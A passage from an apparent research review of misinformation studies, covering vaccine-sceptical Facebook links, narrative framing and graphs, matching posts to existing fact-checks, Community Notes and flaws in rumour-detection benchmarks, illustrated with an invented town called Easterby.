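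The researchers then used ratings from ordinary people and a language model to predict the effect of 13,206 popular links from the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each prediction by the link's view count on Facebook. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports the two totals.

| | Flagged by fact-checkers | Unflagged but sceptical of the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
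| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view | Larger | Smaller |
| Total effect per US Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

A rough calculation reproduces the first total. The 8.7 million views average 0.037 per person across 233 million US users, and at 1.5 points per view that comes to about 0.06 points. Equally persuasive unflagged content would have needed 400 million views to have 46 times the effect. Content half as persuasive would have needed 800 million, or about 30% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links.

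A Chicago Tribune headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, though the article acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the headline received 54.9 million views, over six times as many as all flagged links combined. Its total effect would therefore have matched theirs even if each view had only a sixth of the effect of a view of a flagged link.

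The figure of 46 does not mean that checking false claims is pointless, because Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, and their low reach may be partly due to fact-checking. Some of the unflagged links may also have contained falsehoods that nobody checked, since "unflagged" means only that fact-checkers had not marked the link.

The estimate also depends on adding up small effects. The experiments measured people's intentions after they saw one headline, and ten headlines may not have ten times the effect of one. The data cover only links, not photos, videos or text posts. Allen and colleagues estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated without the sceptical content. But 2.3% of 233 million is 5.4 million, so they must have assumed that only a little over half of the lost intentions became lost vaccinations.

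If the figure is roughly right, a detection system that removed every flagged link and nothing else would have prevented about 2% of the estimated harm from vaccine links.

### How people build a narrative together

The facts in these examples came from newspapers, but readers often added the story themselves. In *What is going on?*, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron distinguish between evidence and frames. Evidence is what people point to, such as a video of a broken voting machine. A frame is an interpretation people use to decide which facts matter and what they mean, for example that someone broke the machine on purpose.

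They studied tweets from 8 and 9 November 2022, when voting machines had problems during the midterm election in Arizona. They sampled 479 of 1.8 million tweets, mostly widely quoted tweets and the comments people added when quoting them. Three coders then recorded the evidence and frames in each.

Evidence appeared in 82% of the most quoted tweets, compared with 45% of a random sample. The random sample had only 60 tweets, so its figure could be off by about 13 points either way. Nearly all tweets about how officials ran the election (94%) contained a frame, or way of interpreting events, but only 39% stated it explicitly. Influential accounts were less explicit than others. When a quoted tweet had no explicit frame, the people commenting on it regularly supplied the same one, that the election was badly run or dishonest. Starbird and colleagues call this pattern "call and response". Users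 escalated the frame in 17% of comments, for instance from calling the election a mess to calling it a fraud, and argued against it in 27%.

Suppose a resident of Easterby posts a photo of an engineer's van outside the water plant. An account with 50,000 followers quotes it and adds "Interesting timing." Commenters mention the council's meeting with a buyer, and one concludes that the council is ruining the water to lower the price. If the account then reposts that comment, its followers can see a complete story, even though the account has made no false claim of its own.

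Evidence and the frame people use to interpret it can also strengthen each other. Gettysburg Connection republished an account of a 2020 rumour in Arizona that Sharpie pens were ruining ballots. The ink did bleed through the paper, but this did not affect the count. People who had heard that the election might be rigged took the stains as proof, and influencers and members of Trump's family spread that interpretation. New reports of stains then made the suspicion more believable.

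Such a narrative can form without a central planner. In *Influence and Improvisation*, Starbird, DiResta and DeButts (2023) followed three misleading stories about voter fraud in 2020 and found that influencers and ordinary users alike produced and amplified the claims, often without knowing the claims were misleading. Removing one coordinating group would therefore probably not have stopped these stories. All of this evidence comes from Twitter during US elections, when campaigns had already led people to expect fraud, so it may be a poor guide to how narratives form in other settings.

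### Memes, screenshots and short comments

Much of this exchange happens outside articles. *How social media users get their news* (Gray, 2026) describes a study that followed Australian social media users over time. Some said they avoided the news, yet they repeatedly came across major events through memes (here, captioned images), quick opinions, posts calling someone out and comment threads. The study covers news in general, so it does not show how often such posts carry false stories.

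Screenshots, captioned images and short comments have little room for context. A screenshot of a headline omits the article and any later correction, and often the date. Someone who saved a screenshot of the Washington Post's first headline could still share it after the newspaper changed the headline. Captioned images and short comments also leave it to readers to interpret the facts.

Screenshots are also hard to count. The studies by Goel and by Allen both tracked links, and a screenshot has none. An analyst who followed only links to the Chicago Tribune article would miss everyone who shared only a picture of its headline.

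### From sentences to a graph

To track a narrative automatically, researchers need to represent it in a way that does not depend on exact wording and can include several claims. They often use a graph, in which the actors are points (nodes) and their actions are labelled lines (edges) between them. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to 17,498 forum posts about Pizzagate, the false theory that Hillary Clinton was involved in a child trafficking ring run from a Washington pizzeria. One believer went to the restaurant and fired a rifle. Supporters of the theory claimed to have found coded evidence in the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta, which hackers had stolen and WikiLeaks had published.

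The program first replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, since "they hid it" doesn't show who hid what. It then analyses the grammar of each sentence and splits it into groups of actor, action and target. From a sentence about emails "stolen from John Podesta, chair of Clinton's campaign", it takes (emails, stolen from, John Podesta) and (John Podesta, is, chair of Clinton campaign).

Posts refer to the same person in many ways, so the program groups the names. It first puts phrases containing "Clinton" or "Hillary" into one large group, then turns each phrase into an embedding and divides the group by meaning. "Clinton Foundation" and "supporter of Clinton" end up in separate subgroups, which keeps Clinton herself separate from her charity and her supporters.

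**Label the links.** Common verbs such as "is" connect almost everyone, so the program looks for verbs that are unusually frequent when two actors appear together:

score = ln(share of the verb in sentences with both actors / share of the verb in all sentences)

Suppose that "hide" makes up 2% of the verbs in sentences that mention both the Easterby council and chlorine, but 0.1% of verbs overall. Its score is ln 20, or about 3.0. If "is" makes up 20% of the verbs in those sentences and 18% overall, its score is about 0.1, so "hide" becomes the label.

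To find the parts of the story, an algorithm divides the graph into communities, sets of actors with many links to one another. The result varies from run to run, so Tangherlini and colleagues ran the algorithm many times. They treated actors grouped together in at least 70% of runs as the core of a community, then added actors grouped with that core in at least 40% of runs.

The researchers followed the graph over time, recording when each actor first appeared, to see whether the story was still growing. Cheng and colleagues used the same three elements to study how long claims last.

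The Pizzagate graph had four main parts: Democratic politics, the Podesta family, restaurants, and child abuse and Satanism. Only actors related to WikiLeaks and the emails connected them, and when the researchers removed those actors' links, the graph split into separate pieces.

### Can the graph distinguish a false conspiracy from a real one?

Tangherlini and colleagues compared Pizzagate with Bridgegate, a real conspiracy in which allies of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes to a bridge in 2013 to punish a mayor.

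| | Pizzagate | Bridgegate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 17,498 forum posts | 385 news reports |
| Groups of actors | 88 | 144 |
| Relationships extracted | 749 | 5,855 |
| Time until all the actors had appeared | About a month | Nearly six years |
| Effect of removing a central actor | Splits apart | Stays connected |

Researchers who compared two cases suggest that false conspiracy theories join unrelated areas of life through a few weak links and stabilise quickly, while real conspiracies stay within one area and keep growing as investigators find more. Two cases cannot establish this, as the researchers acknowledge. One narrative graph comes from anonymous forum users and the other from journalists who covered court cases for years, so the differences may come from the type of source. A true story that reporters built from a single leak might also split into unconnected parts if you removed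 the leak.

The graphs were fairly complete. For Pizzagate, they contained 20 of the 21 actors in a New York Times illustration, counting only actors with more than 50 mentions. The missing actor, "cannibalism", had four. The program also found 84% of the 38 relationships that human annotators recorded. These figures measure only recall. The program's precision is unknown because the study does not report how many of the other relationships among the 749 it extracted were correct. The program also ignores the order of events and cannot process posts as they arrive.

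*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) describes a newer system that follows stories as they move between news sites. It continually collects articles, groups passages with similar embeddings, and estimates whether each site supports or opposes the subject. An algorithm then infers from the timing which sites tend to take stories from which others. The system identified the Gateway Pundit as one of the most influential sites in spreading stories to unreliable sites, and uncovered a network of apparent local newspapers run by one company, Metric Media. Timing is indirect evidence, though, since two sites may both be copying a third.

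### Where narrative tracking breaks down

A claim such as "the plant stopped chlorinating the water on Tuesday" is true or false, but a narrative has no single truth value. Goel and colleagues make this point about the string "vaccines harm people", which could come from a false story about microchips or an accurate report of a rare side effect. A system that finds the string can flag a post as resembling misinformation, but someone still has to read the post.

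The categories also involve political judgement. Starbird and colleagues put 78% of frames under "poor election integrity", which would cover both an invented plot and a fair complaint that machines had failed. Anyone who used that category as a misinformation label would treat the fair complaint as false. Goel and colleagues' library likewise depends on which outlets NewsGuard rated poorly and which claims fact-checkers chose to check. An analyst who sees only the label cannot tell which of these choices produced it.

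Even people who have the facts in front of them disagree about how a story misleads. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *How does Truth Evolve into Fake News?*, collected 950 sets of three texts, each containing a true account, a false version and a later false version. Experts labelled each change as fabrication, denial, distortion or confusion with another event. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.53 for the first change and 0.37 for the second:

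kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the four labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 25%, and these values would mean that the experts agreed on about 65% and 53% of cases. A program trained on such labels learns from examples the experts disagreed about, so a low score for the program may be partly due to the labels.

Graphs, like embeddings, can fail to distinguish a story from its denial, because opponents of a narrative use the same names and verbs as its supporters. "The mayor denies that the council poisoned the water" contains (council, poisoned, water), which the program would count as support. Goel and colleagues found 150 strings when they searched for voter fraud, but kept only 49 after reading them. Some of the discarded strings reported an allegation without asserting it.

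The size of this problem depends on whose posts a system analyses. Only 3% of the tweets from repeat sharers of fake news criticised the article they linked to, whereas 27% of the comments in the Arizona study opposed the frame. Kauk and colleagues removed about a third of their tweets for similar reasons. Estimating each post's stance, as the news-tracking system does, should remove some of these errors but can introduce others.

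Narratives may be hardest to extract from posts whose readers already know the story. *Deep storytelling* examined thousands of tweets about ten incidents in the 2020 and 2022 US elections. In 2020, users spelled out how the supposed fraud worked, but by 2022 they relied more on hints and left their audience to fill in the rest. An equivalent post in Easterby would be "Funny smell again. Wonder who's buying." It mentions neither the council nor the chlorine, so a program that builds its graph from actors and actions has almost nothing to extract.

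## Matching a new post to a claim that has already been checked

Claim matching means finding the existing fact-checks that apply to a new post. A post such as "Funny smell again. Wonder who's buying." gives a fact-checker nothing to look up, but many posts make a checkable claim that someone may already have checked. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) credits Shaar and colleagues with defining the task in 2020 and showing that it could save fact-checkers from repeating work.

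### From a post to a list of fact-checks

Suppose the cousin's post about Easterby's chlorine reaches a fact-checker who has a collection of 50,000 earlier fact-checks. A typical matching system works in five steps:

1. It finds the claim in the post and may rewrite it in a standard form, such as "The Easterby plant stopped chlorinating the town's water on Tuesday".
2. It turns the claim into an embedding. It has already done this for every fact-check in the collection.
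3. It compares the new embedding with the stored ones and keeps the nearest fact-checks, often 50. This step is called retrieval.
4. A slower model, called a reranker, reads the post alongside each of the 50 and puts them in a better order.
5. A person sees the top few, with links, and decides whether any of them answers the post.

The system needs two models because each makes up for a weakness of the other. An embedding model processes the post and the fact-check separately, so it is fast but cannot compare their words directly. A reranker can, but it has to run once for every pair, which is practical for 50 fact-checks but slow for 50,000. The reranker also cannot recover a fact-check ranked 51st if retrieval passes on only the top 50.

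The first step is harder than the Easterby example suggests. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Instruction-following LLMs for Claim Matching* (2025) gives real examples of posts paired with fact-checks. In one, a Twitter user is heartbroken that the series *Friends* is leaving Netflix, and the fact-check examines whether Netflix announced its removal. In another, a user complains that Democrats don't care about an elderly couple sleeping on concrete in California. The fact-check examines whether the photo really shows such a couple, although the user's main point was political.

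Posts that make several claims cause a different problem. *Claim2Vec* (2026), which trains a model to embed claims in many languages, assumes that each claim states a single fact, and lists this as a limitation. The embedding of a post with two unrelated claims will lie between the embeddings of those claims. If the claims' embeddings are at right angles and the post's is halfway between them, its cosine similarity to each is cos 45°, or about 0.71. That is well below the threshold of 0.88 that Cheng and colleagues used to link posts about conspiracy theories, so a system using that threshold might find neither fact-check unless it first splits the post into separate claims.

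*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that searches a database of debunked claims using only the first 100 characters of a text (about 17 words), so that the query resembles a headline. It shows the user any match that scores above 40, with a link to the original debunk, and a second component compares more of the text. The first search would find the claim in the cousin's post but miss one that comes after a long introduction.

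### Scoring a ranked list

Mean average precision at k (MAP@k) is a common measure of how well a system ranks fact-checks. It uses the first k results for each post. For each correct fact-check among them, precision is the share of results up to and including that rank that are correct. The post's average precision is the sum of these shares divided by the number of correct fact-checks that exist for the post. If there are two, at ranks 1 and 3, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. MAP@k is the mean of the average precision over all posts.

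When each post has only one correct fact-check, the average precision is 1 divided by its rank, or 0 if it is not in the first k results. Suppose that a system receives three posts and puts the correct fact-check first for one and second for another, but fails to find it for the last. Its score is

(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition in matching posts with fact-checks, used a simpler measure, success@10. This is the share of posts for which at least one relevant fact-check appears in the first ten results. One of the competing teams points out in *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) that the measure treats a fact-check in the top three the same as one that barely makes the list. Two invented systems show how much this can hide:

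| Rank of the correct fact-check for three posts | success@10 | MAP@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, not found | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 9, 10, not found | 0.67 | 0.07 |

Success@10 is a fair measure for a fact-checker who reads all ten results, but MAP is better for a moderator who looks only at the first two or three.

### Six ways people edit a claim

Developers often test matching systems on fact-checked posts, in the wording that the fact-checker saw. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) tested how well matching works when users edit the claim. They chose six kinds of edit that fact-checkers meet in practice, shown here with invented versions of "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby".

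| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Casing | "THEY TURNED THE CHLORINE OFF IN EASTERBY" |
| Typos and slang | "they trned the chlorine off in easterby smh" |
| Negation | "They did not turn the chlorine off in Easterby" |
| Replaced names | "They turned the chlorine off in our town" |
| Rewriting by a language model | "Easterby's plant has reportedly halted chlorination" |
| Dialect | "Dem don off di chlorine for Easterby" |

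Each kind of edit except dialect had a light and a heavy version, such as replacing one name or all of them. The dialects were African American English, Nigerian Pidgin, Jamaican Patois and Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. This gave 14 types of edit.

Software changed the casing. For the other edits, GPT-4o received a claim and its fact-check and wrote five candidate versions. Given a second prompt, GPT-4o then rejected any candidate unless the fact-check still applied, the main claim was the same, and a typical social media user might have written it.

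Three of the researchers checked this process by reading 60 edits, 30 that GPT-4o had approved and 30 that it had rejected. They agreed with every approval, but judging from their figures, about 24 of the rejected edits were acceptable too. If the rejected edits tended to be the bolder ones, the test understates how much real editing harms matching. The filter removed the most edits when the changes were heavy. In one dataset, only 110 of the 202 test posts still had a valid version with every name replaced.

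The researchers used three datasets, all in English:

| Dataset | Test posts | Average length of a post | Fact-checks to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckThat22 | 202 | 42 words | 14,231 short statements |
| FactCheckTweet | 537 | 38 words | 59,951 full articles |
| Messages from Meedan | 721 | 150 words | 1,261 texts of about 80 words |

Meedan is a non-profit that supports fact-checkers who run tiplines on WhatsApp and elsewhere. The researchers edited posts only in the first two datasets and kept Meedan's messages as a test on unfamiliar material.

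### What older and newer models lose

Magomere and colleagues tested twelve retrievers. One was BM25, a long-established method that compares words and gives more weight to rare ones. The others were embedding models, ranging from small ones that need little computing power to two built from a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in MAP@20 (in points out of 100) for five of the twelve on CheckThat22 when the posts were edited.

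| Edit | BM25 | DistilRoBERTa | Sentence-T5 large | MPNet | NV-Embed-v2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 0.0 | −35.4 | −9.9 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Most typos | −15.0 | −13.9 | −5.4 | −8.4 | 0.0 |
| One negation | +0.5 | +1.8 | −27.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −5.4 | −5.4 | −9.8 | −0.3 |
| Heaviest model rewrite | −0.2 | +5.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| Jamaican Patois | −6.7 | −11.4 | −3.4 | −7.5 | −0.2 |

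With about 200 posts, a single post that drops from first place out of the ranking lowers the score by half a point, so differences of a point or two mean little. The large losses have identifiable causes. DistilRoBERTa treats "chlorine" and "CHLORINE" as different strings, which a developer can fix by converting all text to lower case. Sentence-T5 learned to place contradictory sentences far apart, so a single "not" moves a post away from its fact-check. BM25 cannot match a misspelled word.

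The largest models lost almost nothing on this dataset. On FactCheckTweet, which requires matching posts with full articles, NV-Embed-v2 lost 13 points when every name was changed and at most about 5 for any other edit. Magomere and colleagues suggest that changed names matter more when the fact-check is long. NV-Embed-v2 led a major public ranking of embedding models at the time, so newer models may lose less.

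Rewriting posts with a language model did little harm to matching and sometimes improved it, probably because the model turned untidy posts into clear sentences that resemble fact-checks. This is somewhat reassuring about campaigns that use a model to produce many versions of a claim. But the researchers discarded any rewrite that changed the claim, and they did not try to evade the matcher. A campaign could test its versions against a matching system and post only those the system failed to match.

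### What reranking and retraining recover

The researchers then had a reranker reorder the first 50 results. Of the seven they compared, they chose one that scored 0.918, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.919, and was much cheaper to run. It helped weak retrievers a great deal, adding 12 to 25 points to MPNet's scores on edited posts in CheckThat22. Scores were still lower on edited posts than on unedited ones. With Sentence-T5, the loss from one negation shrank from 27.2 points to 18.5, and with DistilRoBERTa the loss from capitals shrank from 35.4 to 25.5.

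On the same dataset, reranking lowered NV-Embed-v2's score on negated posts by about 8 points, probably because the reranker handles negation badly and worsened a ranking that was already good. On FactCheckTweet, where it could read whole articles, the reranker improved every retriever. Developers therefore need to test a reranker together with the retriever they plan to use.

Magomere and colleagues also tried to make the retriever itself more robust, using MPNet, a small and widely used model. Two of their methods train the model further. Fine-tuning uses 1,195 posts paired with their fact-checks. Knowledge distillation uses about 71,000 pairs of edited and unedited claims to train a copy of the model to give each edited claim the embedding that the original model gives the unedited one. The third method, claim normalisation, leaves the model unchanged and uses GPT-4o to rewrite each incoming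 post in a standard form before retrieval, as in the first step of the pipeline.

The scores below are MAP@20 on CheckThat22, without reranking.

| Model | Typos: unedited posts | Typos: edited posts | Names: unedited posts | Names: edited posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet as released | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| With distillation | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| With fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
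| With normalisation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| With all three | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| NV-Embed-v2 as released | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning mostly made the model better at matching in general. It raised the score on misspelled posts by 9 points and on unedited posts by 14, so the gap between them grew. Normalisation closed the gap but left overall scores almost unchanged. Combining the two worked well, but the larger model scored higher than the combination without any extra training.

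The paper reports gains of up to 17 percentage points on familiar data and 10 on Meedan's messages, but its detailed results show larger gains for some edits, such as 23 points for replaced names. On Meedan's messages, MPNet rose from 0.53 to 0.62, while NV-Embed-v2 with normalisation reached 0.65. These scores are far below those on CheckThat22, even though the system had only 1,261 fact-checks to search. The messages were longer than the tweets and covered different topics and a different period. Results on these messages are probably a better guide to what a tipline can expect.

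The usual argument for small models is that they need less storage and computing time. NV-Embed-v2 represents each text as 4,096 numbers, compared with 768 for MPNet. At four bytes per number, the 264,487 fact-checks in *Lost in translation* would take up about 4.3 gigabytes instead of 0.8, but the larger set would still fit on a laptop. The larger model also needs more computing time for every new post, which matters much more to a platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day than to a fact-checking organisation with a few thousand messages.

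### Why a match is not a verdict

A match shows which fact-check is relevant to a post, but not whether the post is false. Suppose that a fact-checker has found that the Easterby plant never stopped chlorinating the water. All of these posts could bring up that fact-check:

| Post | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|
| "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby" | Attach the verdict |
| "The plant says it never turned the chlorine off" | Leave it alone |
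| "Is it true about the chlorine in Easterby?" | Send the verdict as an answer |
| "They turned the chlorine off in Easterby AGAIN last night" | Check the new date |
| "They turned the chlorine off in Westerby" | Start a new check |

The system therefore also needs to identify the post's stance, which is whether it asserts, denies, asks about or jokes about the claim. A platform that labelled every match as false would have mislabelled the third of tweets that Kauk and colleagues removed for doubting or opposing a story, even with perfect matching.

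A retriever that ignores "not" is therefore useful for finding every post about a claim, but it makes a separate check of stance essential. The paper's negation test also has a flaw. In its example, "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" becomes "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu". Most readers would take the second sentence to mean that COVID-19 is less deadly than flu, which exaggerates the false claim instead of denying it.

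The titles of fact-checks also differ in stance. *MultiCaption* (2026), a study of claims about images and videos, used a language model to compare the titles of 8,197 fact-checks with the claims they examined. About 43% of the titles denied the claim, 31% only rephrased it, and 25% gave only the true account. A system that compares posts with titles would therefore compare some posts with a denial and others with the false claim itself. It is better to compare posts with the claim field in ClaimReview.

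*MultiCaption* also tests for contradiction by asking a language model whether two claims could both be true of the same image or video, yes or no. A claim that is merely less specific than another doesn't contradict it. This test would distinguish "The plant never turned the chlorine off" from the rumour, but it wouldn't distinguish a question or a joke from the rumour, so a stance system needs more than two answers.

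A changed name or date can also make a fact-check inapplicable, depending on what the fact-checker established. One fact-check of the "823 years" claim covers every version of the "money bags" message, whatever month it names, but the accusations against laboratories in Wuhan and Winnipeg need separate checks. Magomere and colleagues' example, in which "a Harvard study" becomes "an Oxford study", is a borderline case. A fact-check that refutes the study's supposed finding covers both versions, but one that shows only that Harvard published no such study does not.

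A retriever that ignores names will find the Easterby fact-check when a user writes "our town", but also when the rumour moves to Westerby. An analyst may welcome the second match, since the earlier check shows whom to ring and what to ask. A platform that attaches verdicts automatically would put a wrong label on the post. A system that shows its matches to a person can therefore use a low threshold, while one that labels posts by itself needs a high threshold and separate checks of stance, names and dates.

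Language models can do some of these checks. In an example from *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025), a post relays information from "a friend who works in a retirement home" in Graz, and the fact-check concerns a claim that 70% of people in hospital with COVID-19 are vaccinated. Llama 3.1 70B identified that both are about how well the vaccine works, but that the post is about deaths in one home and the fact-check is about hospital patients. Their embeddings would probably be close together because the texts share a subject.

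### Matching across languages

A post in one language may need a fact-check in another. *fact check AI at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a competition with one track in which posts and fact-checks shared a language and another in which they did not. Systems had to return up to ten fact-checks for each post, and the organisers supplied English translations of all the texts. Developers can translate everything into English and use a strong English model, or use a multilingual model on the original texts. Translation is simple, but it may garble slang and dialect, which are already hard to match within English.

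Combining models helped. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QUST_NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 7*, used the best of several retrievers to find candidates, had several rerankers each pick ten, and combined the picks by weighted vote. They came fifth in the same-language track and seventh in the cross-language track. *Word2winners at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) reports that combining models raised success@10 by about three to five percentage points over the best single model.

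The competition's score for the same-language track is an average over languages, which can hide poor performance in one of them. A system that scores 0.95 in seven languages and 0.55 in an eighth averages 0.90. *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* found that the drop from success@10 to success@5 differed considerably between languages, even with English translations. A French-speaking analyst may therefore have to read further down the list than a Portuguese-speaking one, even if the average is high.

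Larger collections now exist, including MultiClaim, which covers 39 languages, and the 86-language MultiClaimNet, which *Claim2Vec* uses. But *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* notes that most studies still concentrate on English or a few other well-resourced languages, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026) makes a similar point. Drawing on earlier studies, the second paper reports that models trained on English often transfer poorly to other languages and that retrieval quality varies by language.

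Some research has also moved away from matching. The CheckThat! Lab, a long-running competition that supplied one of Magomere and colleagues' datasets, used to include a matching task. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) lists three other tasks: finding the scientific source that a post mentions, verifying claims about numbers and dates, and writing complete fact-checking articles. Two of the three are multilingual, together covering Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish.

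### Where the fact-checks come from

A matching system can only find fact-checks that exist. Suppose that fact-checkers have covered 30% of the false claims in a language, and that a system finds the right fact-check 90% of the time when there is one. It can match 27% of the claims. Improving the system's success rate to 98% raises this to about 29%, while raising coverage to 40% with the original system raises it to 36%. In languages with one or two fact-checking organisations, writing more fact-checks or improving access to those in other languages would probably help more than improving the model.

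The supply of fact-checks depends partly on platforms, and Meta is reducing its support. Meta has relied on a Community Notes system like X's in the US since its fact-checking programme there ended. On 9 September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards ending the programme there too, but gave no end date. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, objected that notes are not an adequate replacement for fact-checking and often rely on fact-checks themselves. These details come from *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, which takes part in Meta's programme.

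European regulators have pushed for more fact-checking. Meta and TikTok agreed in August 2026 to fact-check misinformation about Spain's border at Ceuta, after a surge there in July left nearly 100 people dead, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy*.

Community Notes cover different posts from professional fact-checks. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts AFP's US bureau had checked since April 2025 had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its old US fact-checking programme, and that the system is still new. Mantzarlis's figures and Meta's claim can both be true, because volunteers choose different posts from AFP.

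Many of Meta's notes would also be of little use to a matching system. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter covered US politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But many gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a claim. Meta publishes only the notes from the past 24 hours, so building a searchable collection requires saving them every day.

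On X, software now writes most of the notes that users see. Any user can request a note on a post, and since September 2025 X has let AI programs as well as people propose notes (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*). X's engineers report that their own program, Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that raters found helpful, but they stress that people still decide which notes appear (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

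DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the share at 55% for September 2026, from six accounts that X runs. In June those accounts drafted about 240,000 notes, and raters found about 3,600 (1.5%) of them helpful. Of all notes on X, 88% have too few ratings to be shown. Automation has therefore made notes easy to draft, but the number that readers see still depends on volunteers' time. DiResta, who builds a competing program, attributes part of the X accounts' success to their free access to X's data and models.

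A displayed note may object to something other than the post's main claim. *Fact-check?* (2026) examines notes that X displayed under posts whose main claim an independent fact-check had judged accurate. It sorts the notes by what they object to, which may be a minor detail, missing context, the way the post frames a fact or an outdated claim. A matching system that treated every displayed note as a finding of "false" would mislabel other posts that make the same accurate claim.

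## Judging by machine whether a claim is false

For claims that nobody has checked yet, developers have built veracity classifiers, which label a claim or post as true, false or misleading. These classifiers differ in the information they use.

| Kind | What goes in | What does most of the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The words of the post | Vocabulary, tone and topic | A label and a score |
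| Source-based | The words, plus the account or site, its other posts, or the replies and reshares | The record of the source and the behaviour of its audience | A label and a score |
| Evidence-based | The claim, plus documents that the system finds | Whether the documents support or contradict the claim | A verdict with sources, or "not enough evidence" |

Three kinds of detector would use different information to judge the cousin's post about Easterby, "They turned the chlorine off on Tuesday and told NOBODY". A text-only classifier may react to the capitals and the hint of a cover-up, and might pass the same claim in calmer words. A source-based classifier would look at the cousin's past posts, which are little help if he mostly posts about football. An evidence-based checker would look for a statement or records from the plant, which are the only material here that bears on whether the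 claim is true.

A language model without web search can use only the text it is given and what it learned in training. It may therefore recognise an old rumour but have no information about one from last week.

### High scores from shared events

By about 2020, the best rumour detectors had reached reported accuracies of around 90%. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, traced much of this success to how researchers had built the datasets. For each event in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two popular collections of tweets, the builders searched for keywords and labelled every tweet they found with the verdict on that event. Twitter15 has 80 tweets reporting the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 are labelled "true" and 78 contain his name, so a detector can learn to treat his name as a sign that a tweet is true.

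Researchers then usually split the tweets at random into training and test sets. In Wu and Hooi's split, about 67.5% of the tweets went into training. If the data include four other tweets about the same event as a test tweet, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is about 99% (1 − 0.325⁴), so the detector only has to recognise the event.

Wu and Hooi repeated the tests with all tweets about an event in either the training data or the test data, never both. The datasets have four equally common labels (true, false, unverified and not a rumour), so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

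| Dataset | Best accuracy, events shared | Best accuracy, events separate |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 89.2% | 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 90.2% | 44.3% |
| PHEME | 69.2% | 43.4% |

The smaller fall on PHEME fits the explanation, because its builders labelled each post separately. Labelling by event also caused clear errors. One tweet in Twitter15 linked to an authentic Reuters photo related to the crash of flight MH17, but was labelled "false" because Snopes had debunked a different photo.

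Twitter16 also merged several older collections to balance its labels. Every tweet from one of them was labelled "true" and had spread quickly with few interactions, so even a detector that uses only the shape of a cascade could score well by recognising tweets from that collection.

Other researchers divided tweets into training and test sets by date. *It's about Time* (2023) found that random division overstated performance by about 50% on datasets with hundreds of posts and about 10% on those with thousands. In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023), the accuracy of the best model on Twitter15 fell by at least 39.4%, whether it was trained on older tweets and tested on newer ones or the reverse. Because accuracy fell in both directions, the likelier cause is that the training and test sets no longer shared events, not that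 people gradually changed how they write rumours.

### New publishers, topics and years

Wu and Hooi's remedy was to add each account's other posts, which raised accuracy by about 14% on average over the best competing method. It works because most accounts in these datasets have posts that all carry the same label. But a new account has no history, and a detector that relies on the source may only be learning which sources had posts labelled false in its training data.

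Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 4.2 million articles that 488 publishers produced between 2017 and 2022. They took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site that rates publishers. They trained a text classifier to tell whether an article came from a reliable or an unreliable publisher, then tested it on kinds of articles they had left out of training. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

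| What the training data lacked | Score on familiar articles | Score on the missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| Other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
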